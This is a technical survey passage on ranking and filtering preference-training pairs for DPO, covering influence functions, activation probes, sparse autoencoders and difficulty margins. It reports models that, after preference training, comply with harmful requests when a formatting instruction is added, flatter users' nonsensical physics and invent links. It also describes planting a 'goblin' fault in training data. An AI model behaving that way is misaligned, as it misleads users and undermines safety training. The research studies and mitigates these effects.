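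Removing 10% of the data gave the best result, raising accuracy by 1.5% over training on everything, but the gain was not statistically significant. With 1,000 test pairs, each accuracy figure is uncertain by about three percentage points in either direction, so the experiment was unlikely to confirm an effect of this size. When 10% of the data was removed, influence scores did better than random removal, and gradient similarity did about as well as random.

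For helpful pairs the order was reversed, and gradient similarity was evidently better at finding the pairs the model most depended on. Removing the 30% of pairs ranked most helpful by gradient similarity brought the retrained model down to chance, while removing the top 30% by influence score left it at about 56%. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias speculate that helpful pairs lie in flat regions of the loss, where the Hessian makes little difference, and that harmful pairs lie in steep regions, where it matters.

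Their own figures fit this explanation poorly. The two methods largely agreed on the worst pairs but hardly at all on the best. If both remove mostly the same harmful pairs, a difference between the retrained models is hard to attribute to curvature and could easily be noise. The collapse after removing the helpful pairs is too large to dismiss as noise. On this evidence, gradient similarity can identify pairs that a reward model needs, but neither method has been shown to improve a reward model by pruning its training data.

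## Scoring pairs by the model's activations

Another way to score pairs is to run each response through the model once and use its activations, the numbers the network produces on the way to its output. This takes less compute than calculating a gradient for every pair.

At each layer, a language model represents every token as an activation, a list of typically a few thousand numbers. Averaging the activations over a response's tokens gives one vector for the whole response. Responses that share a trait, such as refusing a request, often differ from other responses in a consistent direction. A probe is a simple test for that direction. One way to build a probe is to average the vectors of responses with the trait and subtract the average for responses without it. The dot product of this vector with a new activation indicates how strongly the trait is present. Researchers can also test whether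 the direction affects the model's behavior by adding the vector to the activations while the model generates text, which is called steering.

Building a probe requires naming a trait first, but training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large set. Each vector is a feature, and a person or a language model labels it by reading the texts in which it is most active.

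### From a behavior to a ranking

Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri at Goodfire used a probe in the experiment on OLMo 2 7B in which removing flagged pairs cut harmful compliance by 63%. They had noticed that DPO made the model comply with certain harmful requests, but only when the user added a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. For one request to write disinformation, the DPO model refused all 100 times without a word limit but complied 95% of the time with one. The SFT model always refused both versions.

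To isolate this behavior, Xiao and Aranguri had another language model write 8,000 harmful requests and add one to three instructions about form to each. They sampled 100 responses per request from both models, with and without the instructions, and had GPT-5-mini rate them for toxicity. They kept only the 150 requests for which the DPO model gave toxic responses with the instructions and the other three combinations of model and prompt gave none.

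Let $a(x,y)$ be the average activation of response $y$ to prompt $x$ at layer 20 of the SFT model. For each of the 150 requests, $y_i^{\text{DPO}}$ and $y_i^{\text{SFT}}$ are the responses of the two models. The behavior vector $v$, the pair vector $u_d$ and the score are

$$v=\frac{1}{150}\sum_{i=1}^{150}\big[a(x_i,y_i^{\text{DPO}})-a(x_i,y_i^{\text{SFT}})\big],\qquad u_d=a(x,y_w)-a(x,y_l),\qquad \text{score}(d)=\frac{v^{\top}u_d}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert u_d\rVert}$$

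The score is a cosine similarity, so it lies between −1 and 1. A high score means the chosen response differs from the rejected one in the same way the DPO model's answers differ from the SFT model's. Here the behavior is unwanted, so the highest-scoring pairs are the candidates for removal.

Subtracting one response from the other mostly cancels what they share, such as the topic, as it does in the DPO gradient. But the score leaves out the gradient's weight $1-\sigma(m)$, so it can't reflect how the pairs' weights change as the model learns some pairs before others.

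The behavior vector also includes any other difference between the two sets of answers. Suppose compliant answers are longer than refusals, and $v$ has a component of 3 for compliance and 4 for length. A pair that differs only in compliance scores 0.6, while a pair that differs only in length scores 0.8. The ranking would put harmless pairs with longer chosen responses first.

Xiao and Aranguri checked their vector by steering the SFT model with it. The model began to comply with harmful requests that included instructions about form, but its answers to the same requests without those instructions hardly changed. The vector therefore captured the behavior they were looking for, although steering doesn't rule out that the vector also has other components, such as length.

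The score appears to measure compliance in general, not just compliance with harmful requests. In the five highest-scoring pairs (0.57 to 0.59), the chosen response complies with a request for crude, sexual or mocking writing and the rejected one refuses. In the five lowest-scoring pairs (−0.57 to −0.63), the chosen response refuses and the rejected one complies, but one of these requests is for a sarcastic critique of a children's television show, which is hardly harmful. Removing the top pairs could therefore also remove some that teach the model not to refuse harmless requests.

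### What retraining showed

For comparison, Xiao and Aranguri ranked the same 378,000 training pairs in two other ways. The first scored each pair by the difference between GPT-5-mini's toxicity ratings of its two responses. The second used LESS, adapted to DPO, with the 150 requests as its target set. For each ranking, they changed the highest-scoring pairs and repeated DPO from the SFT model. They tested each resulting model on 120 requests of the same form from a public collection of real chatbot conversations, with 100 responses to each request.

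| Change to the training data | Reduction in harmful responses | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the probe's top 30,000 pairs | 63% | Math and instruction following about the same; slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
| Swap the labels of those pairs | 78% | Slightly worse at math; slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
| Drop all pairs with a response from any of four source models | 84% | No significant change in math |

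The write-up's main text reports that filtering did not increase refusals of harmless requests in testing, but an appendix reports a slight increase after both filtering and swapping.

The probe did better than both the LLM judge and LESS after the removal of 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, but worse than both at the smallest removal size. Someone who plans to delete only a few thousand pairs therefore has no reason to expect better results from the probe, though it is cheaper to run.

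Scoring the full dataset with the probe took about 12 H100-hours, or roughly $30. LESS took 128 H100-hours, or about $320, and the LLM judge cost $500 in fees. These figures don't include the search for the 150 requests, which involved generating and rating about 3.2 million responses. Including it would raise the totals for both the probe and LESS, which used the same requests, but not for the judge, which needed only a written instruction.

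The 84% reduction came from filtering pairs by which models wrote their responses. Twenty language models wrote the dataset's responses, and GPT-4o graded them. The response with the highest grade became the chosen one, and the rejected one was picked at random from the rest. Xiao and Aranguri ranked the pairs, calculated what share of each model's chosen responses fell in the top 3,000, and dropped every pair with a response from any of the four models with the highest shares. They tried several rankings, and the best result came from a variant of the probe that compares each pair with all 150 differences separately and keeps the highest similarity.

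This removes far more data than the other two changes. If all 20 models had contributed equally, about 37% of the pairs would include a response from at least one of the four. The set of four models also differed for each ranking, so the result is weak evidence about which models were responsible.

The same unwanted behavior was even stronger in OLMo 2 32B, but a ranking computed for one model may not work for another. When Paulo and colleagues filtered harmful advice from SFT data, the most influential examples differed between model families and sizes, and scores worked best on the model used to compute them.

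### Concept Influence and its approximations

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation, starting from influence functions, for why comparing activations should predict the effect of training. It replaces the usual target of influence functions, the loss on a particular answer, with the activation of a concept.

An ordinary influence function traces everything in the target answer, including incidental details. In one example, a fine-tuned model encouraged violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Influence functions mainly picked out training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. When the target was instead an "evil" direction in the model's activations, the top-ranked examples were about criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression.

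Let $f_v(x)=v^{\top}a(x)$ be the strength of the concept $v$ in the activation for $x$, and let $x_T$ be a target prompt with its answer. Putting $-f_v$ in place of the target loss in the influence score gives

$$C(d)=-\nabla_\theta f_v(x_T)^{\top}H^{-1}g_d$$

A positive score means that training on $d$ strengthens the concept. (Kowal and colleagues write the formula without the minus sign.)

To get from here to a probe, they first replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, as gradient similarity does. They then use the chain rule. The parameters affect the concept only through the activation, so its gradient is $J_T^{\top}v$, where the Jacobian $J_T$ contains the derivatives of the activation with respect to the parameters. The training example's gradient can likewise be written as $J_d^{\top}\delta_d$, where $\delta_d$ is the gradient of its loss with respect to its own activation. (Parameters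 in later layers have no effect on the concept, so they drop out of the product.) This leaves

$$C(d)\approx-v^{\top}M\,\delta_d,\qquad M=J_TJ_d^{\top}$$

The matrix $M$ describes how a change learned from the training example carries over to the target prompt. If we replace $M$ with the identity, we assume that the change carries over in full and in the same direction. The score is then $-v^{\top}\delta_d$, which measures whether lowering the loss on the example would move the model's activation on that example toward the concept.

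The last step removes the remaining gradient. Training pulls the model from the answer it would have given, $y'$, toward the answer in the data, $y$, so Kowal and colleagues use the difference between the two activations:

$$C(d)\approx v^{\top}\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big]$$

This score is called the projection difference. Leaving out $a(x,y')$ gives an even simpler score, the vector filter. Xiao and Aranguri's score for a preference pair has the same form as the projection difference, but it uses the rejected response in place of the model's own answer and divides out the lengths of the vectors.

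The derivation shows what the simple scores ignore, but it does not bound the resulting error. In particular, the last step relies on an analogy between a loss gradient and a difference in activations, which may point in different directions.

| Method | Time to score 1,000 examples | Speed relative to Concept Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds | About the same |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | 1 |
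| Projection difference | 142 seconds | 8.2 times as fast |
| Vector filter | 57 seconds | 20.4 times as fast |

The times for the first two methods don't include preparing the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is larger.

Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on SFT examples, not preference pairs. They used four datasets in which half the examples were harmless and the other half contained misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or math mistakes. They ranked the examples, removed some, retrained the model and had a language model judge how "evil" the retrained model's answers were. Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. The two scores that take less compute beat ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice, where the training data resembled the test questions. On the math mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples.

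That pattern fits the derivation, since replacing $M$ with the identity is most plausible when the training and target prompts are alike. Xiao and Aranguri's highest-ranked pairs were similar to their target requests, and many included detailed instructions about tone and format. A score that saves compute this way is more likely to miss pairs that cause a behavior but have prompts unlike the target prompts.

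The vector filter performed best on a real dataset of assistant conversations with no planted harmful examples. Training a base model on the whole dataset raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an "evil" score of 0.8. If the "evil" scale runs to 100, as in the first experiment, these differences in safety are small, though the filtered training needed far less data.

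### Describing what the labels reward

Using probes or Concept Influence requires choosing a behavior or concept to look for. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead produces a readable list of what a dataset's labels reward. It uses a separate embedding model, not the activations of the model that will train on the data, to turn each response into a vector. It then trains an SAE on the difference between the two vectors in each pair. The SAE has only 32 features, and about four are active for any one pair.

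A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the responses. To check this description, a second language model labels 300 other pairs using only the description. Movva and colleagues discard the feature if these labels don't match its actual values significantly better than chance. Finally, a logistic regression estimates how much each remaining feature raises or lowers a response's chance of being preferred, controlling for the difference in length.

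Across seven datasets, this short list predicted labels with about two-thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing. Some preferences conflicted between datasets. In Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points, while in HH-RLHF, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. Training on both datasets therefore teaches the model contradictory lessons about refusal.

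The list describes correlations, and the obvious explanation for a correlation can be wrong. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasized sustainability lost 34 points, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically center or left. Judging from the pairs, the reason seems to be that sustainability had little to do with what users were asking. A model trained on these labels might still learn to avoid the subject when it is relevant.

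Movva and colleagues also used the refusal feature to change the data, flipping up to 1,000 Chatbot Arena labels on the pairs where the feature was strongest. They then retrained a reward model with 3 billion parameters. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other results stayed within the margin of error. This is a large effect for so few labels, but they didn't test a language model trained with this reward model.

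Embeddings are unlikely to encode whether an answer is correct, so Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively right answers, such as math and coding. The embeddings are also the same whichever model will be trained on the data, so the list can't account for what that model already does.

### Predicting what DPO will change

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) made predictions from the model's activations, then checked them by training. Their dataset, Dolci, has roughly 260,000 pairs. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on the accompanying SFT data, then trained an SAE on its layer 24 activations. Single features can be too narrow to describe a behavior, so they grouped features that tend to occur together.

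For each pair and each group of features, they calculated a signed difference: the share of features active only in the chosen response minus the share active only in the rejected one. They also sorted the pairs into clusters by which features appeared in either response, regardless of the label. The prediction for feature group $m$ in cluster $k$ compares the average signed difference $u_m$ inside and outside the cluster:

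$$\Delta_{k,m}=\operatorname{mean}_{\,d\in k}\,u_m(d)-\operatorname{mean}_{\,d\notin k}\,u_m(d)$$

Suppose refusal features have an average signed difference of −0.30 among pairs about illegal activity and +0.05 among other pairs. Then $\Delta$ is −0.35, which predicts that DPO will make the model refuse requests about illegal activity less often. Subtracting the average for other pairs is necessary because chosen responses tend to be longer, which makes many features look preferred. Bhalla and colleagues kept only results that had the same sign in both halves of the data.

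They then sampled responses to Dolci prompts from the model before and after DPO and measured how much each feature group had changed. The predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.9, so they accounted for about 90% of the variation in the actual changes. A second version of the method, which starts from groups of similar prompts, had an $R^2$ of 0.58. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the lower figure partly to the small size of these groups. Many contain only about 0.1% of the data (about 260 pairs), which may be too few to change the model noticeably.

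An $R^2$ of 0.9 is impressive for a prediction made before training. It applies mostly to widespread features such as formatting, tone and standard refusal phrases, and the test prompts came from the same dataset as the training pairs. It also measures predictions about groups of pairs, not the effect of removing any particular pair.

The method found behaviors that a developer might not think to test for. Many chosen responses in Dolci complied with unsafe requests, often ones presented as fiction, which helps explain why DPO on this dataset weakens the model's resistance to such requests. In narrower contexts, the model learned to praise users for nonsensical ideas about physics, to add invented links when asked about sensitive topics, and to write fan fiction in which characters' flatulence kills the fish in a pond. According to Goodfire, which is building the method into a commercial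 product, overall sycophancy barely changed, so a general sycophancy test would have missed the praise for nonsensical physics.

To check the approach against a known answer, Bhalla and colleagues planted a fault. They rewrote the responses to 5% of the SFT prompts to mention goblins. For 5% of the preference prompts, they generated new pairs in which the chosen response brought up goblins and the rejected one answered normally. The resulting model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated questions. They then tried four remedies during training:

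- **Token filtering** leaves out the words that express the trait.
- **Inoculation prompting** adds a prompt asking for the trait during training, so that the model has less need to learn it as a default.
- **Activation steering** adds the trait's direction to the activations during training, for a similar reason.
- **Reward shaping** subtracts a multiple of the trait's score from the reward.

All four greatly reduced the goblins. The experiment is better evidence that the method can fix a fault than that it can find one, though Goodfire presents it as proof of both. The researchers knew what they had planted, and they built the goblin direction from separate examples written for that purpose. They also didn't test removing whole pairs, since deleting the planted ones would have restored the original dataset.

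Real behaviors were harder to remove. Reward shaping did best at restoring refusals of harmful requests, and its results were fairly consistent for models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Filtering can only prevent the model from learning what the removed data teaches, while a stronger shaping term can push the model further than the data would. Even the best remedy only partly reduced the fan fiction, the physics flattery, the invented links and a tendency to recognize benchmark questions. The improvement was statistically reliable only for the links, and the model still invented more of them than before DPO.

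The fan fiction example suggests why. Bhalla and colleagues removed the relevant preference pairs with a keyword search, but DPO still made the behavior more common. They found a much larger cluster of similar examples in the SFT data, so other pairs may have strengthened what the model had already learned. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports a similar problem in SFT, where no attribution method, including probes, beat random removal on most behaviors.

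Filtering preference data to reduce one trait can also reduce related traits. When Bhalla and colleagues filtered the data with a linear probe for a single kind of formatting, such as bold text, the model also used fewer tables, emojis and other decorations. The probe had evidently learned a general direction for style. SAE features were more specific but reduced the targeted formatting less. Anyone who filters with a probe should therefore measure a few related behaviors as well as the targeted one.

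### When opposing pairs compete

In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels tried to predict changes across a wide range of values in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, where a value is a consideration that the model's answers favor, such as intellectual property rights or luxury. They tested the model on about 44,000 questions, each comparing two of 265 values, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results to score each value. Scores for safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO.

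For each value $k$, they took a direction $v_k$ from example answers. They then averaged its dot product with the pair vectors of the whole DPO dataset:

$$\text{predicted change}_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d} v_k^{\top}u_d=v_k^{\top}\bar u$$

The second form shows that the prediction depends only on $\bar u$, the average pair vector. Sun and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.741 between predicted and actual changes, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

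That figure is less impressive than it looks. Sun and colleagues found that most of the change during DPO came from the model refusing less often, and concluded that their method was probably detecting just that. For many of the values, the answer that expresses the value most strongly is a refusal, so a change in how often the model refuses moves all of those values together. Predicting that one change correctly can produce a high correlation across the whole list.

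The researchers later rewrote the test to avoid refusals and extended the work to other models and datasets. The changes were still related to refusal, though less strongly. Most predictions were better than chance. Activations worked better than text embeddings for DPO but worse for SFT. The researchers nevertheless called the results "somewhat inconclusive".

They also found that 1% of the data gave about the same predictions as all of it. This would be expected if the relevant signal is spread throughout a dataset, because a few thousand random pairs are enough to estimate an average well. The method therefore takes very little compute as a first check, but such a small sample would probably miss most of a group as small as the fan fiction pairs.

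In the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, the chosen responses are safer than the rejected ones, so the pair-vector method predicted that training would make the model safer. Instead, the model became less safe. The researchers' explanation is that even the chosen responses were much less safe than what the model would have written by itself. The pair vector cannot capture this because it leaves out the model's own answer, which the projection difference includes.

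Their most important objection, which applies to any method that ranks pairs, is that every behavior has a top-ranked pair, even a behavior that the dataset as a whole discourages. For example, after DPO, Olmo began to validate the beliefs of a user who appeared to be experiencing psychosis. When they ranked the training pairs with Xiao and Aranguri's score, the top pair favored compliance, which seems to explain the change. But the bottom pair favored refusal, and the ranking can't show why the model learned from the top pair and not the bottom one.

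Xiao and Aranguri found the same situation when they clustered pairs by similarity to test prompts. Two clusters of prompts contained harmful requests that the model had begun to accept after DPO. One cluster matched pairs that taught compliance, and the other matched pairs that taught refusal. Removing the top-ranked pairs and retraining can show that they contributed to a behavior, but not why the pairs that taught the opposite didn't prevent it.

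The average pair vector shows which side is stronger overall, but that is only part of the answer. The Olmo study trained the model on 16,000 preference pairs, then trained it again from the same starting point with every label flipped. Flipping the labels reverses the average pair vector without changing its length, so if the average determined the outcome, the two runs would have produced equal and opposite changes. But the flipped labels, which pushed the model toward refusal, had a larger and more predictable effect on its values. The study concluded that making this model safer was easier than undoing what SFT had already taught it.

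## Scoring pairs by difficulty

A difficulty score measures how hard it is for a model to rank a pair as its label does. Most difficulty scores are based on what the model has already learned, which pair vectors leave out. Calculating a score requires no target set or named trait, so a developer can sort a whole dataset before anyone has noticed a problem. However, the score doesn't show which behavior a pair affects.

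### Origins in work on classifiers

The idea comes from research on classifiers, models that assign each input one of a few labels. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, recorded the probability that a classifier gave to each training example's label after every epoch, or full pass through the data. If these probabilities are $p_1,\dots,p_E$, the example's confidence is their mean and its variability is their standard deviation:

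$$\text{confidence}=\bar p=\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}p_e,\qquad \text{variability}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}(p_e-\bar p)^2}$$

On a map of these two numbers, most examples have high confidence and low variability, which makes them easy to learn. A smaller group with low confidence and low variability is hard to learn, and Swayamdipta and colleagues found that many of these examples were mislabeled. They called examples with high variability ambiguous, meaning that the model keeps changing its prediction, even though people may agree completely about the answer. A model trained only on the most variable third of a commonsense-reasoning dataset scored 87.6% on a separate test, compared with 86.0% for a model trained on the full dataset.

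Later work found the same mixture among hard examples. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) reports that hard-to-learn examples are frequently mislabeled. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) scores an image by how deep in the network its prediction settles, and both mislabeled and merely confusing images get high scores.

For a preference pair, the probability of the label is $\sigma(m)$, which could be averaged over epochs in the same way. But DPO often runs for only one or two epochs, which leaves few values to average. Training on a pair also raises its margin, so a high probability may only show that the model has memorized the pair. Versions for preference data therefore usually score each pair with a model that was not trained on it.

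### Learned step and validation loss

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, define two such scores. Let $m_t(d)$ be the implicit margin of a held-out pair $d$ after training step $t$. The learned step is the point after which the margin stays above a threshold $\delta$:

$$\text{LS}(d)=\min\{\,t_0 : m_t(d)>\delta\ \text{ for all } t>t_0\,\}$$

A higher learned step means a harder pair. The experiments use a margin threshold of 0.4, which corresponds to a 60% probability for the label. Suppose a pair's margin reaches 0.5 at step 100, drops to 0.3 at step 200 and is above 0.4 at every later step. Its learned step is 200 because the margin stays above the threshold only after that step. Scoring held-out pairs prevents the order of the training data from determining which pairs look easy.

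The learned step requires a new evaluation of every pair after every training step, so Gao and colleagues use a cheaper substitute for whole datasets. The validation loss is the ordinary DPO loss on a pair, calculated with a model $\hat\theta$ that trained on other pairs:

$$\text{VL}(d)=-\log\sigma\big(m_{\hat\theta}(d)\big)$$

To get a validation loss for every pair in a dataset, they follow these steps:

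1. Split the dataset at random into two halves.
2. Train one model with DPO on each half, starting from the same SFT model both times.
3. Use each model to calculate the loss on the pairs in the other half.
4. Repeat with two new random splits, then average the three losses for each pair.

This takes six models in all. Since each trains on half the data, the preparation costs about as much as three ordinary DPO runs.

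With a single scoring model, validation loss gives held-out pairs the same difficulty ranking as the signed implicit margin, because the loss always falls as the margin rises. Averaging over several models can change the order a little. For example, a pair with margins of 3, 3 and −3 has an average loss of 1.05, compared with 0.69 for a pair with three margins of zero, so the first pair is harder by validation loss even though its average margin is higher.

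Validation loss measures how poorly the rest of the dataset predicts a pair's label, so it can miss systematic errors. If fifty near-copies of the novelist pair all have the flattering answer marked as chosen, each half of the data will contain about 25 of them. Each model then learns the error from one half and predicts the same wrong labels in the other, so all fifty pairs look easy. A single reversed label among many correct ones is much more likely to get a high loss.

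### Implicit and explicit margins

The implicit margin can also serve as a score by itself, with a low value meaning a hard pair. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025) calculates it with a Llama-3-8B model that has already been through preference training and the SFT model it came from, then uses the selected pairs to train other models. The score therefore measures difficulty for the scoring model, and different pairs may be hard for the model being trained.

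Qi and colleagues keep the pairs with the lowest margins, while Gao and colleagues delete the pairs with the highest validation losses. If their scoring models ranked the pairs' difficulty the same way, Qi and colleagues would keep the pairs that Gao and colleagues delete. We can only find out which approach works better by training models on the selected pairs.

Qi and colleagues' argument for their choice doesn't quite match their method. They reason that a margin near zero is a borderline case, where the model is most uncertain and the gradient weight is largest. The model is most uncertain there, but the weight $1-\sigma(m)$ keeps growing as the margin becomes negative. In the argument, they set negative margins aside as signs of a reversed preference, but their method picks the lowest signed margins, not those closest to zero. If more than a tenth of a dataset has negative margins, the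 hardest tenth contains only pairs the model ranks against their labels.

A low absolute implicit margin, $|m|$, identifies borderline pairs, where the model hardly prefers either response. Swapping the two responses leaves $|m|$ unchanged, so this score contains no information about whether the label is right.

Both versions run into a problem before training starts, when every implicit margin is still zero. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, get around this by training a small model with DPO on 2,000 random pairs and comparing it with its original version. (They leave out the factor $\beta$, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 their margins are ten times as large as margins that include it.) Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, borrow a different margin from SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model:

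$$m_{\text{Sim}}=\beta\left[\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}\right]$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. The formula compares the per-token probabilities the model assigns to the two responses, so it can rank pairs using the model before preference training. But it reflects everything that makes text probable, including format and phrasing, not just what preference training would teach.

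The explicit margin comes from an outside reward model:

$$e=r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)$$

A small explicit margin suggests that the two responses are close in quality. The margin doesn't depend on the language model, so it measures how clearly the reward model's scores separate the responses, not how hard the pair is to learn. Gao and colleagues compared the margin with validation loss. Their difficult pairs tended to have longer responses and more negative explicit margins, but the distributions for easy, medium and difficult pairs overlapped heavily, and the differences were not statistically significant. GPT-4 ratings were no better as a substitute for validation loss.

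| Score | What it takes to calculate | Whose difficulty it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Learned step | A DPO run on other data, with every pair evaluated after every step | The model in training |
| Validation loss | Six DPO runs on half the data each, then scoring | The model in training, or a smaller stand-in |
| Signed implicit margin from existing models | Four forward passes per pair, no training | The existing model |
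| Absolute implicit margin in SimPO's form | Two forward passes per pair | The model about to be trained |
| Explicit margin | Two forward passes per pair, or none if the dataset includes the scores | The outside reward model |

Qi and colleagues took 83 minutes to score about 77,000 pairs, select a tenth of them and train on that tenth, while training on the full dataset took 126 minutes. This time saving depends on already having a suitable scoring model. Gao and colleagues report that reproducing their method with a 7B model takes about 8 H100-hours.

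None of these scores has a natural cutoff. Gao and colleagues call a pair difficult if its loss is above a chosen percentile of the dataset, so even a dataset of very simple pairs has some "difficult" ones. A fixed threshold would not help either. *ξ-DPO* (2026) shows that the spread of the initial margins differs between datasets, so keeping the same share of pairs can require very different thresholds.

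### Alignment potential

Some researchers have kept pairs with large explicit margins and others have kept pairs with small implicit margins, and both groups reported better models. Huang and colleagues combine the two. Their starting point is the relationship behind DPO: for the best possible model under the penalty, the implicit margin equals the difference between the two rewards. If the outside reward model is right, the explicit margin is therefore the target, and the implicit margin is how far the model has come. The signed gap between them is

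$$M_+=e-m$$

A large gap means that the model has much left to learn from the pair. Huang and colleagues replace this with a version that uses absolute values, which they call alignment potential:

$$M_{AP}=|e|-|m|$$

For example, one of their pairs asks whether Tabasco sauce and hot sauce are the same thing. The explicit margin is 6.9 and the implicit margin is 6.3. The pair looks valuable by explicit margin alone, but its alignment potential is only 0.6 because the model already prefers the chosen response almost as strongly as the reward model does.

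Subtracting one margin from the other only makes sense if their scales are comparable, which isn't guaranteed. Huang and colleagues therefore divide each absolute margin by its standard deviation across the dataset and multiply the implicit term by a constant $\alpha$, which they choose from five values between 0.25 and 5. With a very small $\alpha$, the ranking approaches that of the explicit margin, and with a very large one, it approaches a ranking by how undecided the model is. Two people who both select by alignment potential could therefore choose quite different pairs if they use different values of $\alpha$. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the need to tune it as a limitation.

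They also argue mathematically for preferring large gaps. They prove that, in a simplified setting where each response has its own parameter, training on the pair with the largest $|e-m|$ at every step takes less than half as many steps as choosing pairs at random. In their simulation, random choice took about six times as many steps as choosing the largest gap. But the proof assumes that the reward behind $e$ is exactly right. It also uses $|e-m|$, not $|e|-|m|$, so it doesn't support taking the two absolute values separately.

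### When the scores disagree

In the first of two invented pairs, the frank answer to the novelist is marked as chosen. The reward model's margin is +4 in favor of that answer, but the language model's implicit margin is −2, in favor of flattery. The second pair consists of two birthday messages of almost equal merit, and both margins are +0.5. We assume that the margins are on the same scale and that the implicit ones come from a model at the end of a DPO run on other pairs.

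| Score | Novelist pair | Birthday pair | Harder pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned step | Not learned by the end | Learned during the run | Novelist |
| Validation loss | 2.13 | 0.47 | Novelist |
| Signed implicit margin | −2 | +0.5 | Novelist |
| Absolute implicit margin | 2 | 0.5 | Birthday |
| Explicit margin | +4 | +0.5 | Birthday |
| Alignment potential | 2 | 0 | Novelist (more left to learn) |

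The first three scores treat a pair as hard when the model disagrees with its label. The absolute implicit margin and the explicit margin treat it as hard when the two responses seem close. "Hard" is therefore ambiguous in this literature, so anyone who reports removing hard pairs needs to give the formula and the scoring model.

Real datasets contain many such conflicts. Deng and colleagues plotted implicit and explicit margins for UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of about 61,000 pairs, and found only a weak correlation. Many pairs with strongly positive implicit margins had strongly negative explicit ones. The implicit margins from a 1B and a 3B model of the same family matched closely, though. Explicit margins can also differ between reward models. Some of the pairs with the widest margins under one strong reward model had margins near zero under another with similar benchmark results.

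A conflict can also reveal an error by the reward model. One prompt in the data that Huang and colleagues used contains a plot summary of the film *Zulu Dawn*, a question about what Zulu soldiers are called, and an instruction to write "No answer" if the question is unanswerable. The summary doesn't give the name, so "No answer" is correct. But the reward model gave the response "Impis" a score of 11.2 and the correct response 5.0. The dataset's labels are based on these scores, so the wrong response is marked as chosen, with an explicit margin of +6.2. The language model preferred the correct response, which makes the implicit margin −5.5.

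The two versions of the gap treat this pair very differently:

$$M_+=6.2-(-5.5)=11.7,\qquad M_{AP}=6.2-5.5=0.7$$

In $M_+$, disagreement between the two models raises the score. The pair scores 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, and would be among the first a developer selects. In $M_{AP}$, a stronger preference by the language model always lowers the score, whichever response it prefers. The pair's score drops to 0.7, below the average of about 1.3.

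To check whether this works in general, Huang and colleagues took the top 10% of pairs by each score and asked GPT-4 to judge 1,000 pairs from each group. GPT-4 agreed with the labels more often in the group chosen by $M_{AP}$. The correction therefore seems to remove wrong labels, although GPT-4 also makes mistakes and may make some of the same ones as the reward model.

The same correction also lowers the rank of the correct pairs that are most useful for training the model. For the novelist pair, $M_+$ is 6, but $M_{AP}$ is only 2. If the model had already learned to prefer frankness by the same margin, $M_{AP}$ would still be 2, so the score can't distinguish a preference the model has already learned from one it has backwards. Using absolute values protects against errors by the reward model, but it means trusting the language model whenever it strongly prefers one response, and preference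 training exists partly because those preferences are sometimes wrong.

In the Zulu example, the language model may have given the wrong answer a low score because it was a single bare word rather than because it was incorrect. The implicit margins here use log-probability per token, and that word scored −8.9. In the Tabasco pair, the bare answer "1" also scored very low, at −7.7, compared with −1.4 for a response that included an explanation. Two examples are only weak evidence that the model assigns low probability to bare answers.

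Deng and colleagues resolve conflicts in the opposite way. They convert each margin to a number between 0 and 1 that stands for the probability that the label is right, and combine them as if the sources made independent errors. For two sources with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the result is

$$P=\frac{p_1p_2}{p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

If the explicit margin gives a probability of 0.9 and the implicit margin gives 0.1, they cancel out and $P$ is 0.5. If both give 0.9, $P$ is about 0.99. This method ranks pairs high when both margins strongly support the label, whereas alignment potential ranks such pairs low because the model has little left to learn from them. The probabilities are rough because they come from cutting off each margin at two tuned limits and rescaling it.

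### How stable the scores are

A score is of little use for judging individual pairs if repeating the calculation gives a different ranking. Gao and colleagues tested whether rankings were repeatable by measuring the learned step of 300 held-out UltraFeedback pairs in 40 runs, training each of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on ten subsets of the training data. The models learned the pairs in much the same order every time. Validation loss ranked the pairs similarly, and its average had a Spearman correlation with the average learned step of 0.92 to 0.93 for each model.

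This is good evidence that validation loss can replace the learned step. But averaging over runs removes much of the noise, so the rankings from a single run would probably match less closely. Gao and colleagues also conclude that the consistent order reflects a difficulty inherent in the examples. This goes further than the result supports, because all the runs trained on samples of the same dataset and would share any stylistic preference or systematic labeling error in it.

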